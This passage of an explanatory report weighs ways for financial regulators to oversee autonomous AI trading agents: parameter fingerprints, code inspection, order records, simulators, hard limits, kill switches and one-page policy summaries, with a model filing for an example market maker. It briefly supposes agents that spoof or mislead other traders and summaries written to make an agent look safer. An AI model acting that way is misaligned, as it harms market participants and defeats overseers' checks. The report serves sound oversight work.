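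The regulator also needs to know that the tested model is the one that trades. The firm could deposit a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters with each filing, which would reveal any later substitution without disclosing the parameters. Godinot and colleagues review stronger tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a firm prove a fact about its model while keeping the model secret. These can need a lot of computing power and the firm's active cooperation. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the regulator then has to trust the manufacturer.

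### How the summary compares with other means of oversight

Regulators have other ways to oversee an agent, and most of them do not depend on the firm's honesty to the same degree.

The most intrusive option is to inspect the source code, as the CFTC planned before it gave up the idea in 2020. The original plan, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), would have required firms to keep their code in a repository and open it to officials without a subpoena. Firms feared leaks of their most valuable property, and a revised version in 2016 would have required a subpoena or a vote by the agency's commissioners for access. If officials had a learned policy's parameters as well as the code, they could run the agent and test it themselves, though they still could not understand the policy by reading them.

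Order records show what the agent did, including the orders it cancelled, and the firm cannot easily edit the venue's copy. But they do not show how the agent will act in future markets, and they may not even settle disputes about past events. Researchers who studied the flash crash of 2010 had detailed order data and still disagreed about its causes.

A simulator can show what the agent would do in new situations, if the simulated market is realistic enough. A hard limit on orders gives the regulator no information about the policy, but it works even if nobody understands the agent. It is also the only one of these tools that can prevent a bad order even if nobody has noticed the danger.

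A person or program has to decide when to use a kill switch. The Bank of England is exploring such switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). If the trader stops the example agent after its first sale on the stressed day, the firm still holds 20 lots that somebody has to sell. If a regulator switched off every market maker at once to protect the market, the order book would empty.

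| Means | What the regulator learns or gains | Cost | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy summary | What the firm expects the agent to do, and when | Low to read, moderate to write and check | Moderate, because it contains thresholds |
| Source code and parameters | How the firm trained the agent, and a copy to test | High, needs specialists | Very high |
| Order records | What the agent did | Moderate, since venues already hold the data | Moderate |
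| Simulator tests | What the agent would do in new situations | High to build, low to repeat | Low if the model stays at the firm |
| Hard order limits | A cap on some kinds of damage | Low | Very low |
| Kill switch | A way to stop the agent | Low to install, possibly high to use | Very low |

The risk that a summary will reveal trading secrets is easy to underestimate. A rival who knew that the example agent sells everything when the spread reaches five ticks could cancel its own orders to widen the spread, wait for the sale and buy cheaply. Regulators would have to keep the thresholds confidential, and could publish at most a version of the summary without numbers.

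The summary is most useful alongside order records, simulation and hard limits, because the regulator can use it to decide which records to check, which situations to simulate and where a limit is missing. On the example agent's stressed day, a cap on market sell orders would have slowed the damage, but without the summary nobody would have known to set one for a market maker.

### Explainability, human review and accountability

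Financial authorities disagree about how much understanding of a model they should demand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, sets out both sides. It says that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand. It also warns that strict demands for explanations could block useful innovation, and that the available tools can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

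The paper concludes that authorities may have to accept models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the firm has adequate safeguards. For example, when a bank uses such a model to calculate how much capital it must hold, the authority could set a minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. The equivalent in trading is a hard limit. The paper also says regulators should train their own staff to assess models. It mostly concerns the models of banks and insurers, so it offers trading supervisors a general approach but no test of it.

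According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper also lists the lack of a ground truth among the weaknesses of explanation tools. This is much less of a problem for a policy summary, because anyone with the order records can check whether a network sold 20 lots, even though nobody can look up the true reason for the sale.

In 2026, regulators have debated the role of human oversight as well as the models themselves. In April the Dutch regulator, the AFM, took the traditional view in *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), calling for visible human oversight and clear responsibilities and warning that one model's defensive reaction can spread through the market extremely quickly. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports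 that in May executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

The sceptics have a strong case in fast markets. The example agent needs only two decisions to sell its holdings, and a trader who must approve each sale will either delay it while prices fall or click "yes" without thinking. Reviewing orders one by one also does little to reveal patterns across them, such as spoofing.

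But accountability alone has a weakness, which Blattner, Nelson and Spiess identify in discussing fines. Penalties come only after the event, and the authority often can't tell a bad choice from bad luck. A senior manager whose agent caused a crash could say that nobody had foreseen the behaviour. That defence would fail if the manager had signed a summary that included the withdrawal at five ticks. If the summary had left out the withdrawal, the regulator could ask why the firm's tests had missed it.

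People can also review the agent before trading starts, when they have time to think. A reviewer who reads the summary and rejects the agent, or asks for a limit on its sales, has more influence than one who watches it sell. On this point, the AFM's demand for human oversight is compatible with the other officials' emphasis on accountability.

Firms would like to know more precisely what regulators expect. In October 2026 the UK regulator, the FCA, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained in Investment Week that these findings reveal little about what the FCA expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). With a standard form for describing an agent, firms would at least know which questions they have to answer.

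### A model filing for the example agent

The filing below fits on one page and uses the corrected summary. It assumes that the agent's reward consists of profit and a penalty for holdings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Earns the spread by quoting on both sides of the book. The reward is profit minus a penalty for holdings. Nothing in it penalises misleading orders. |
| Spread of one tick | Quotes on both sides. Seen on 490 of 500 days. |
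| Spread of two to four ticks | Quotes only on the side that reduces its holdings. Seen on nine days, all at two ticks. The firm tested three and four ticks only in invented situations. |
| Spread of five ticks or more | Cancels its quotes, sells its entire holding at market, then waits with no orders. Seen on one day, when it sold 40 lots in two decisions. The best bid held 20 lots when it started. |
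| How to stop it | Stop the agent itself. Cancelling its orders does not prevent sales at market. Somebody must then manage any remaining holdings. |
| Fidelity where the evidence is weakest | Correct in all 200 decisions at five ticks or more, but all 200 come from one day. Counted as a single trial, this supports a rate of only 5% or more, at 95% confidence. |
| Not tested | Stressed markets when the agent has sold short, volatile markets when it has no holdings, wider spreads than on the one stressed day, trading alongside copies of itself, loss of a data feed. |
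| Tests chosen by the regulator | None so far. |
| Responsible people | One named owner for the code and one for its use. |
| Version and period | Version 1, with the fingerprint of its parameters. Covers 500 days of trading. |
| Expiry | When the firm retrains the agent or makes any other material change, and after 12 months in any case. |

The expiry date is the least convenient entry for the firm. If it retrains the agent every month, it needs 12 filings a year, and a regulator overseeing hundreds of agents would soon stop reading them. A short renewal is a workable compromise. The firm runs the new version and the last fully tested one on the same situations, including some that the regulator chose, and reports every important difference. If there are none, the regulator extends the old filing.

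### Which decisions the filing supports

A regulator can use this filing to decide what to ask next. It could start with the obvious steps of requesting a test of the agent with a short position in a stressed market and demanding a cap on how much the agent may sell through market orders when the book is thin. It also has reason to check whether the agent's ten days without two-sided quotes broke its agreement with the venue.

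It is also useful after an incident. If the order records show that the agent withdrew at three ticks, the filing was wrong or out of date, and the firm has to explain which. Regulators could automate some of this checking. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies already use AI to monitor exposures and communications.

A regulator would learn more from comparing many firms' filings than from reading each one alone. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when AI agents at different firms respond to similar information. No single firm can foresee that danger. A regulator with filings from ten market makers could sort them by the spread at which each agent withdraws. If six withdraw between four and five ticks,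 the market has a weak point that no single filing shows.

The filing does not justify letting the agent trade without hard limits, because the evidence of how the agent behaves under stress comes from a single day. It also cannot rule out manipulation by the firm, because an agent can follow every rule in its summary and still mislead other traders. The regulator cannot use it to predict how far prices would fall after the agent's sales, because that depends on who else is left in the market.

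No published trial appears to have tested policy summaries on working regulators. The closest substitute is Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, in which law students judged a model for bail decisions. A trial with regulators would not be hard to design. Supervisors could examine a set of simulated agents, some with a hidden fault such as spoofing or a sudden withdrawal. Half would get only the order records, and the other half would also get summaries, a few of them deliberately written to make an agent look safer than it is. The researchers would count the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. The misleading summaries would matter most, because supervisors who trust them might find fewer faults than colleagues who had no summary.
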